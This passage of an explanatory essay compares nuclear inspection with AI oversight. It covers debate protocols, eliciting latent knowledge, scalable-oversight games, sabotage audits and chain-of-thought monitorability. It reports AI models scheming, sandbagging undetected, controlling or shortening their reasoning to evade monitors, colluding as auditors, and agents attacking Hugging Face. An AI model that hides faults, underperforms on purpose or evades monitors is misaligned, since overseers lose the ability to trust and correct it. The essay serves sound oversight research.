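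In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed a related method in which the tester deletes the last answer from a real conversation and has the new model write another. The earlier answers still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of such conversations, and judges still rated those begun by Claude models as more like real use than the others. A model might learn to notice when earlier answers attributed to it don't sound like its own.

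A company could also make real use look more like a test. Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting the inputs that a released system receives so that they match the tests. In the game, waiting remains the best policy unless this brings the chance of recognising real use with certainty below 1 in 1,001. That may be possible for a system that does one narrow job, but a general assistant that reads its users' files and browses the internet will keep encountering material that no tester could have made up.

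The remaining option is to check real use as it happens. Suppose the waiting assistant from the game commits 100 faults in 10,000 uses, and the company reads a random 5% of its work and recognises every fault there. The chance of catching at least one fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average the company catches the first after about 20 faults. These are again derived figures, and a strategic assistant that knew about the checks might save its faults for the few occasions that mattered most. Random checks work here for the same reason as random visits to a nuclear plant. Even when the assistant knows that a use is real, it can't assume that nobody will inspect it. But the company learns of the problem only after the assistant has done some harm, and only if the people or programs that read its work can recognise a fault.

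## When a weaker inspector can check a stronger party

Reading a sample of an AI system's work exposes a fault only if the reader can recognise one. That becomes harder as the *capability gap* widens, meaning how far the inspected party outperforms the inspector in the matter inspected. Nuclear inspectors rarely face a wide gap, because they know about as much about enrichment as the engineers they visit. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a weak checker can catch a much stronger liar, at least for some kinds of claim. This counts against the view of some writers on AI that a wide enough gap would make inspection useless.

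### Why superior capability might defeat inspection

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra compares the developer of a very capable AI system to an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company. The child has no trusted adult and must hire a chief executive using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants want to help, some ("sycophants") want to please the child in the short run, and some ("schemers") want the money and power for themselves.

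The child can ask each applicant for a strategy, but can't tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. It can look for someone who decides as it would, but that person would run the company with an eight-year-old's judgment. A trial period doesn't solve the problem either, because a schemer will behave well until the job is secure.

The argument rests on four premises:

- The child can judge only outward behaviour.
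- The applicants understand the tests better than the child does.
- Some of them have a reason to deceive.
- The child will discover a bad choice too late to undo it.

A developer is somewhat better off than the child, since it can examine a model's internals and interview thousands of identical copies. Whether the premise about tests holds also depends on what the child tries to check. An eight-year-old can't assess a five-year plan, but can probably find out whether the staff were paid. Cotra offers the story as an imperfect analogy and reports wide disagreement about the premise on deception. Optimists expect advanced models to behave more like tools or to act out of habit, while pessimists expect training to favour systems with long-term goals.

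In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real one. He gives four reasons AI safety research may not work that way.

Good behaviour and well-hidden bad behaviour look alike. The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals were caught doping, and investigators established only years later that he had doped too. If a developer changes how it trains a model and then sees less deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

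Karnofsky's next reason comes from *King Lear*. Lear's daughters flatter him while he is dividing his kingdom and turn on him once they have it. An AI system might similarly behave well only while people can switch it off, and nobody can safely test this by giving it a real chance to seize control. This problem doesn't require a capability gap, because the daughters' ability to turn on Lear depended more on having his power than on being cleverer than him. More skilled inspectors would therefore not remove it.

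The other two reasons concern systems that researchers can't yet study. In 2022 Karnofsky compared safety research to testing human medicines on mice, because the models of the time could hardly deceive their supervisors. Later models are more capable of deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, planned to give wrong answers in a biology test. Karnofsky also worries that systems far beyond human ability might coordinate so well that one couldn't supervise another, or manipulate their own internals to mislead anyone reading them. He doesn't claim to know whether such systems will arrive.

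### Getting a system to report what it knows

The most precise version of the argument is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows but its inspectors can't see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate it with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

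Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the system could hardly have predicted the video without representing the swap or tampering somewhere in its computations, so an inspector would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions using the model's own computations. People would train it on simple cases in which they know what happened, then ask it about difficult ones. Two very different reporters could emerge:

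- A *direct translator* puts what the system knows into human language.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training cases, because people are right about those cases. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the inspector needs the truth. If people get some training cases wrong, the human simulator scores higher. With 50 wrong labels among 10,000, it can match all 10,000, while the direct translator's correct answers to those 50 are marked wrong.

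In one of several remedies that Christiano and colleagues consider, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the case using their knowledge of what they did. If people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, the operator might exploit one while the observer checks only three others. A reporter that simulated that observer would then fail in training. But a reporter that checked all 100 would pass, and would still miss an attack based on physics no person knows.

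AI assistants could teach people more physics. Christiano and colleagues argue that this might not be enough, even if the assistants worked perfectly and honestly, because training a network to predict something can take far fewer resources than explaining it. A model might learn how proteins fold long before anyone had the resources for a system that explains why they fold that way.

This argument assumes that the system has the knowledge, that people can label only what they understand, and that training has no built-in preference for the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues also set a very high standard, since they reject a method if they can describe any possible case in which it fails, however unlikely, and they want a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than training the system without it. They therefore show that known methods can't guarantee an honest reporter,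 not that real systems will become human simulators. An inspector who can use more computing power or accept some risk has more options.

A weaker inspector may be able to look for unusual reasoning without translating it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the SmartVault report, aims to separate cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases in which it predicts tampering. The inspector could then raise an alarm without having to explain how the tampering worked.

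### Checking can be easier than doing

Inspectors can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, though all three arguments assume they can't. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

In that case the stronger party gives an answer that the weaker party can check directly. An *interactive proof* can work even when no such answer exists. The weaker party (the verifier) asks questions that the stronger party (the prover) can answer reliably only if its claim is true.

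Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a famous example in the 1980s. It concerns *graphs*, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Suppose a prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. With 100 dots there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to relabel them, so the verifier can't try them all, and a failed search for a match proves nothing. The verifier instead does the following:

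1. It secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. It asks which graph it started from.
4. It repeats this 20 times and accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

If the graphs really differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which one it is looking at. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, and the prover can only guess. No amount of intelligence helps, because the copy contains no information about the coin. A liar survives with probability

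(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. The verifier needs only to flip coins and shuffle labels.

This depends on the result of the coin flip staying secret. If a lying prover can guess the hidden choice correctly 90% of the time, it survives 20 rounds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The verifier would need 132 rounds to reduce that to one in a million. If the liar always knows the choice, no number of rounds is enough.

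Real systems also make honest mistakes. A truthful prover that errs in 1% of rounds would fail the 20-round test 18% of the time. If the verifier accepts 18 or more correct answers, that prover passes 99.9% of the time, and a liar who can only guess still passes just once in about 5,000 attempts. But tolerating mistakes makes it even more important to keep the choice hidden, because a liar who guesses it with 90% accuracy now passes 68% of the time.

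An AI developer can keep such secrets from a fresh copy of a model more easily than the IAEA can keep its plans from a government. But a person's "random" choices tend to follow patterns that a capable model might learn, and a system with access to the testing computer might read the choice directly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently looking for this kind of information, so the random choice has to be made somewhere such agents can't reach.

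This kind of proof also requires a prover that wants to succeed, so it offers no protection against sandbagging.

### Debate between two strong systems

A second AI system can do some of the work that the inspector can't. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum debate in which two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested for each setting.

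In their example, Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the debate by checking how long the express service takes, without comparing the two destinations in full.

A larger example is counting the primes below a million, of which there are 78,498. If Alice claims 78,499, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those two figures must be false. Bob points to it, Alice has to split that half again, and so on. After about 20 splits a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can catch an error of one in the total just by adding some figures and testing one number.

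In general, Alice should win a debate with one statement from each side only if she can make a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. If H is the judge's verdict on the question *q*, this condition is

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Irving and colleagues show that a judge with modest computing power could in theory settle any question in PSPACE by hearing a long enough debate of alternating statements and replies. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the evidence the debaters reveal is genuine.

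Their small experiment met the last condition by design. Two programs argued about an image of a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a third program, which acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debate can therefore help a judge who sees little, but this one saw only pixels and didn't face the rhetoric a human judge would.

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that Cotra's child could also use debate, having the applicants criticise each other so that the child would need to check only basic facts. Pessimists in Cotra's account reply that schemers would rather cooperate against the child. Rewarding the winner of a debate helps only if the debaters want that reward more than whatever they could gain by cooperating.

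The assumption of unlimited computing power causes a separate problem, because the number of steps an honest debater needs may grow exponentially with the size of the question. For a question of size n = 100, that could mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a 31-digit number, whereas a polynomial such as n³ gives a million. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which for a large program would mean documenting how and why every part works.

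### When nobody can find the flaw

Shorter debates, which follow only one line of argument, are vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so difficult that neither debater can find the false one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it appeared in experiments.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which. If only one range contains a factor and Bob picks at random, he has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it. Alice then divides the range he picked into ten more, and he picks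 again. After six rounds, he has about one chance in a million of having picked the range with the factor every time.

A judge could also run the fast test, but other questions may have the same structure without such a shortcut. A dishonest system could defend a bad plan with a thousand technical claims, one of them false, and its opponent might be unable to tell which one.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the estimate's error.

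If one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If the claim is true she gains 0.1, and if it is false she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so the confusion she created earns her nothing. She also receives an opening payment that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate for the whole question. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, so she gets very little of that either. In the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

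To win, an honest Alice must know the answer to every piece of her argument. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that ρ is small in the following bound: if each piece has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of being overturned. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to fail, because it could be that exactly one step is wrong every time.

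Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method needs stability only so that honest arguments win. It tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it somewhat less useful, but it should still resist false arguments. The researchers suggest having computers check mathematical proofs separately and reserving debate for questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can still get a particular debate wrong. The estimator may need much more computing power than the prover, and the bound on that power grows roughly eightfold for each extra claim in a step. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers would have to find such an estimator through ordinary training. The main theorem in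 an earlier preprint contained an error, which three of the authors later found and fixed, so experts can evidently overlook a flaw in a long argument even when nobody is trying to hide it.

### Can anyone check that a system has no harmful aims?

The claim that an AI system has no harmful aims may not be definitely true or false, unlike the claim that two graphs are isomorphic or that a number is prime.

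Better tests may not be enough to distinguish a model's strategy from a mere habit. Smith and colleagues suggest that for current models, there might be no fact about whether a behavior is a strategy or a habit. If so, a debate about the model's aims has no right answer.

Even if the question has an answer, the debate may never reach anything the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. A debater could show the judge a training document or activations, but the two sides would still disagree about what this evidence implies about the model's aims.

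An inspector could replace the claim about aims with one about behaviour, such as "this system will not sabotage its developer's work in any situation". Debate suits this claim better, because an opponent can refute it with one situation where the system sabotages the work. If the opponent finds none, there may be none, or one may exist but be as hard to find as the factors of a large number. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage, such as a real opportunity to escape all human control.

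Guarantees of average accuracy are poorly suited to preventing rare, deliberate harm. Under the assumptions of its theory, prover-estimator debate can ensure that a system answers 99% of questions correctly. That still allows 100 wrong answers in 10,000, and those could be the 100 that matter most, so a system that waits for a few valuable opportunities to cause harm could meet the guarantee.

These methods work better on narrower claims. Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask whether the diamond is in the room, because the answer doesn't depend on what the AI system is trying to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two systems, an author and a reviewer, arguing about a large change to a program. The reviewer says that a certain function gives the wrong result. The author traces the calculation and cites the documentation of a *library*, ready-made code that the function uses. The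 reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

An inspector could use such debates to check much of a system's work without determining the system's goals. But debates can check only work that somebody submits. They would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing at Hugging Face, and, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, no test can catch harm that the evaluator can't recognise.

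### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors may one day use a test closely related to the graph test, but for a different reason. If two states agree to dismantle warheads, each will want to know that the other isn't handing over fakes. The inspectors have the skill to recognise a real warhead by opening and measuring it, but the owner won't allow that because the design is secret.

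In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this. A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In their protocol, inspectors compare each item with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both and counting how many reach each detector. Normally the counts would form a picture of the design, so the owner secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture.

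Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to a certain detector. The owner loads that detector with 700. A real warhead then brings the total to 1,000 there and at every other detector, so the inspectors see a blank image apart from random variation. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through brings the total to 1,200, so the inspectors can detect it.

The owner could try to cheat by loading only 500 for the fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes with the reference and which with the item. Half the time, the altered set ends up behind the reference warhead, where a total of 800 reveals the cheating. The probability of cheating undetected through ten rounds is 1/1,024. As with the graphs, the dishonest party must commit before it learns the inspector's choice.

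The method needs a reference warhead known to be genuine. Inspectors might get one by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A developer inspecting an AI system has no such reference, because nobody can supply a capable model that is known to be harmless. The developer also doesn't need zero knowledge, since it already owns the weights and lacks only an understanding of them.

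An outside evaluator's position is closer to that of the warhead inspectors. A company might use related methods to prove, without handing over the weights, that its customers receive the same model the evaluator tested. That would expose a company that submitted a tamer version for testing.

### When the weaker inspector can succeed

A weaker inspector can check a stronger party if several conditions hold together:

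- **The claim ends in something the inspector can check alone.** A library version or a single prime number will do. A statement about what a model ultimately wants will not, at least with present tools.
- **The inspectee can't predict the inspector's choices.** The inspector should draw them from a source outside the system's reach and reveal them only after the system has committed itself.
- **Any second system has a real interest in exposing the first.** Two copies of one model may share the same hidden aim, and training both on the same reward doesn't guarantee that they will remain opponents.
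- **The honest side can make its case.** It must be able to find the flaw, or at least give reasonable odds on where it lies, with the computing power it has.
- **The inspector's own judgement is sound at the last step.** Debate can reduce a hard question to an easy one, but if people consistently get that easy question wrong, a dishonest debater can steer every argument towards it.
- **The inspector can afford to say no.** In each of these methods the stronger party has to earn acceptance, and a claim fails if the party can't support it. Some honest systems and correct answers will fail too. A developer that releases the system anyway, because a competitor is close behind or because the rejected work looked useful, loses the protection that the method was supposed to give.

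## Measuring the gap between inspector and inspected system

IAEA inspectors have an uneven record, even though they have studied much the same physics as the engineers they visit. They missed a whole weapons programme in Iraq, but in 1992 they exposed a false declaration by North Korea within months. Neither result depended much on which side had the better engineers.

### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check declared reactor fuel. Iraq was meanwhile developing enrichment methods in other buildings at the same site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter. One method separated uranium isotopes with huge magnets. Few foreign analysts were looking for it, because the United States had used it for its first uranium bomb and later abandoned it. The inspectors had lacked information about where to look, but the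 equipment was not hard to understand, and specialists soon recognised it once inspectors had wide access after the war.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the plant, including dust from surfaces, and laboratories compared two substances in them. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero, so the ratio shows how long ago the separation took place. After *t* years it is roughly

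americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.048*t*) − 1

or about 5% after one year and 10% after two. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead they pointed to at least three rounds, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plant's engineers presumably knew about this decay too, but apparently did not expect anyone to date such small traces. The analysis showed that the declaration was false, but it did not show how much plutonium was missing. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

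Iraq had better information than its inspectors, while the inspectors in North Korea had better instruments than the state did. Anyone measuring a capability gap therefore has to measure it for a particular task and count information, instruments and time as well as intelligence.

### What nuclear inspectors borrow

The agency found the North Korean waste sites with the help of American satellite photographs, which the United States let it show to its board. An inspectorate can thus use capabilities it could never afford, but it sees only what the state that owns them chooses to share, and that state may have its own reasons for suspecting a particular country.

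Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Ten clauses forbid states from interfering with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in bilateral treaties, although the database also includes multilateral ones.

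Inspectors can also choose a task that needs less skill. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. They had to recognise a banned missile, which they could do without understanding missile design as well as the factory's engineers did.

AI inspectors will often need machine-learning expertise, which is expensive. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The lowest of those engineers' salaries is almost four times the highest inspector's. Pay is a crude measure of skill, and some people would accept less to work for a public body. But nuclear agencies recruit from fields with few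 private employers, whereas an AI inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspects. Its staff's knowledge would also go out of date faster, since AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

### When the auditor is another AI model

A developer can make up for a shortage of experts by using other AI models as auditors. AuditBench did this with a small Claude model, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor its successor in tests. A model can read thousands of pages of records in the time a person takes to read a few, and the developer can run as many copies as it can pay for.

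The weakness of this arrangement is that the auditor may share the inspected model's blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, they share most of their weaknesses. The paper found that AI judges give higher scores to models that this measure rates as similar to them, and that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. An auditor from another company may therefore be less independent than it appears.

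An invented example shows how much an audit could weaken when the auditor comes from the same family as the model it inspects. The model has left 100 faults in its work, 40 of which come from misunderstandings common to its whole family. An unrelated auditor catches 70 of the faults. A same-family auditor catches none of those 40 and 70% of the other 60, so it finds 42. If 20% of systems are faulty and sound systems always pass, then at these detection rates the chance of a fault after a clean result is 7% with the unrelated auditor and about 13% with the same-family one. Adding copies of the same-family auditor would not help, because each would miss the same 40 faults.

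This example involves only ignorance, but an auditor may also favour work from its own model family. FAR.AI's team demonstrated this with a model trained to approve dangerous answers written by a copy of itself. A developer can test for both problems by planting faults in work from several model families and comparing the auditor's detection rates.

### Games between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap widens. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They counted how often each Guard beat each Houdini and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

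*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* and *H* are the two players' ratings at that game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only within a certain range, because a model below that range can't play at all and one above it already plays perfectly.

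They checked this idea with a counting game. Players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who opens with 1, then always adds five minus the number the opponent just added, will reach 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. No opponent, however clever, can beat that strategy. An inspection task with this property would remain safe at any gap if the inspector were good enough to find the winning strategy.

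The results from the four oversight games are less regular. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer by discussion and voting. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate, better judges picked the right side more often, but better debaters gained no advantage over them. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens. General ability again helped the monitor but made almost no difference to the AI trying to escape.

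Backdoor Code, in which the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it, was the exception because general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. But stronger Houdinis mostly got better at writing flaws that worked, and their working flaws were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker Houdinis.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of inspections, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and so on. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first inspector in general ability, each of those points adds one point to a model's rating in the game, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so all four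 succeed about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). If the Guard has no such advantage, splitting the gap into steps only adds chances to fail.

Applying this method to the ratings from the four games gave these estimates for a final system 400 points above the first Guard:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
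| Mafia | Find the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find the flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an escape | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in Debate, so the Debate score is hardly better than the others. The Guard can score low in Wargames even though general ability helped only the Guard there, because a Guard that starts far enough behind can improve faster than its opponent and still lose most games. In the three games where ability helps the Guard more, a given gap should reduce the Guard's chance of winning less when both models are strong than when both are weak.

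Nobody ran these chains of inspections. The estimates are extrapolated from lines fitted to single games, assuming that the lines continue and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. The Houdinis were also playing an assigned role, and many of the flaws they put in code would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk from any real system. The differences between games are more useful, because they suggest that developers should choose inspection tasks where extra ability helps the inspector more than the inspectee.

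Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk accumulates if every new generation of systems needs a successful inspection. If each inspection has a 10% chance of failure, the chance that seven in a row succeed is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

### Sabotage by an equal

An inspector can do badly even without a gap in general ability. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a human expert as a stand-in for a future AI saboteur. The expert completed ten new AI safety research projects honestly, then repeated most of them while trying to reach a false conclusion without being caught, which produced ten honest records and twelve sabotaged ones.

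The sabotaged records contained 33 acts of sabotage. Seventeen were major, meaning that they would badly distort the main conclusion unless someone corrected them. In one project, the saboteur never tried the version of an attack that worked, and reported that the attack had failed. The code had no errors, so to catch the sabotage an auditor had to notice that an experiment was missing.

Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, spending up to 90 minutes on each. They could see the final report, the code, and a log of file changes and commands. They also had two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8, could consult other AI models, and could run their own experiments with no limit on computing power. They knew that about half the records contained sabotage.

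The human auditors' AUROC was 0.59, which is not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified a mechanism in 17% of the cases where they could have done so, partly identified it in 9%, and missed it in 74%. For 16 of the 33 mechanisms, no auditor gave even a partly correct answer.

Finding one problem did not lead the auditors to the others. One record contained three major sabotage mechanisms, including a learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes a model) that was far too low. All five auditors at least partly identified the low learning rate, because the saboteur had carelessly run a comparison that exposed it, but none found the other two mechanisms.

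Nine AI auditors examined the same records without the supplied audits, and they were not allowed to run experiments. The table shows three of the strongest auditors. The first column of figures includes half credit for partial answers.

| Auditor | Average score for identifying mechanisms | Fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 25.8% |
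| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.1% | 31.8% |

Astra and Fable 5.1 also distinguished sabotaged from honest records somewhat better than people did, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73. The models probably outperformed people at identifying mechanisms, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

Combining auditors helped because they noticed different things. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two mechanisms that no person had identified even in part, and people found one that every AI auditor missed. But even with all the human and AI reports combined, 13 mechanisms were never fully identified. This count is generous, because it assumes that someone could pick out the right diagnosis from many wrong ones.

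More capable auditors tended to do better. Shenoy and colleagues compared the nine models' results with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. The correlation was 0.84 for identifying mechanisms and 0.59 for AUROC, which measures how well a model tells sabotaged records from honest ones. With only nine models, a standard approximation gives likely ranges of 0.40 to 0.97 for mechanisms and −0.12 to 0.90 for AUROC. The AUROC result is therefore consistent with either a strong link to general ability or none. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the comparison does not establish a general scaling relationship.

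The saboteur was a person of roughly the auditors' ability, so greater intelligence can't explain most of the failures. The saboteur knew the honest result before starting and had days or weeks to think, while each auditor had 90 minutes. A real AI saboteur might have to guess that result, and researchers who tried to predict the outcomes of six of the projects were fully right only 40% of the time. But the saboteur in the study had to attack nearly every project, while a real AI saboteur could wait for an easy one. No auditor, human or AI, identified any mechanism in the two attacks the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch.

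One person carried out all of the sabotage, so Shenoy and colleagues present their results as a calibration point, not as an estimate for sabotage in general. They also did not test AI auditors on sabotage by models from the auditors' own family, which the auditors might be worse at catching.

These audits also produced many false alarms, which the earlier formula left out. If an inspection catches a share *d* of faulty systems and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones, a clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by

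(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

When the human auditors flagged every record they thought at least 50% likely to contain sabotage, they flagged 55% of the sabotaged records (*d*) and 35% of the honest ones (*f*). At those rates, the absence of a flag lowers the odds of sabotage by only about 30%, so a 20% chance becomes about 15%. A flag is hardly more informative when sabotage is rare. If 100 of 10,000 projects contained sabotage, the auditors would flag about 55 of those 100 and more than 3,400 honest projects.

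### GPT-6 Astra

An AI system's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, gives its inspector information that Shenoy's auditors lacked, because their log recorded what the saboteur did but not what the saboteur was thinking. *Monitorability*, how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from this text, fell in OpenAI's most capable model of September 2026.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. Monitors that could also see the model's actions generally did worse too, while those that saw only the actions did better. Most of the decline occurred because Astra's reasoning was often very short or missing. Much of the difference disappeared in comparisons of longer passages.

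Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI gave models a problem and an instruction on the style or content of their reasoning. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI says it is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked. It also rules out changes in architecture, though this is disputed.

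The most worrying results concern sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that checked the chain of thought for sandbagging caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

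Some of the problem lies with the monitors. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of the sandbagging on that test by either model, even when nobody had told the model to hide it. Sabotage was easier to catch. In one set of tests, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost all of Astra's attempts. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in text about something else, so a task that requires a long chain of thought should still leave evidence.

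These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do when asked rather than what it tends to do. In one partial exception, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and merely mentioning that a monitor was reading its reasoning made that monitor less effective. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

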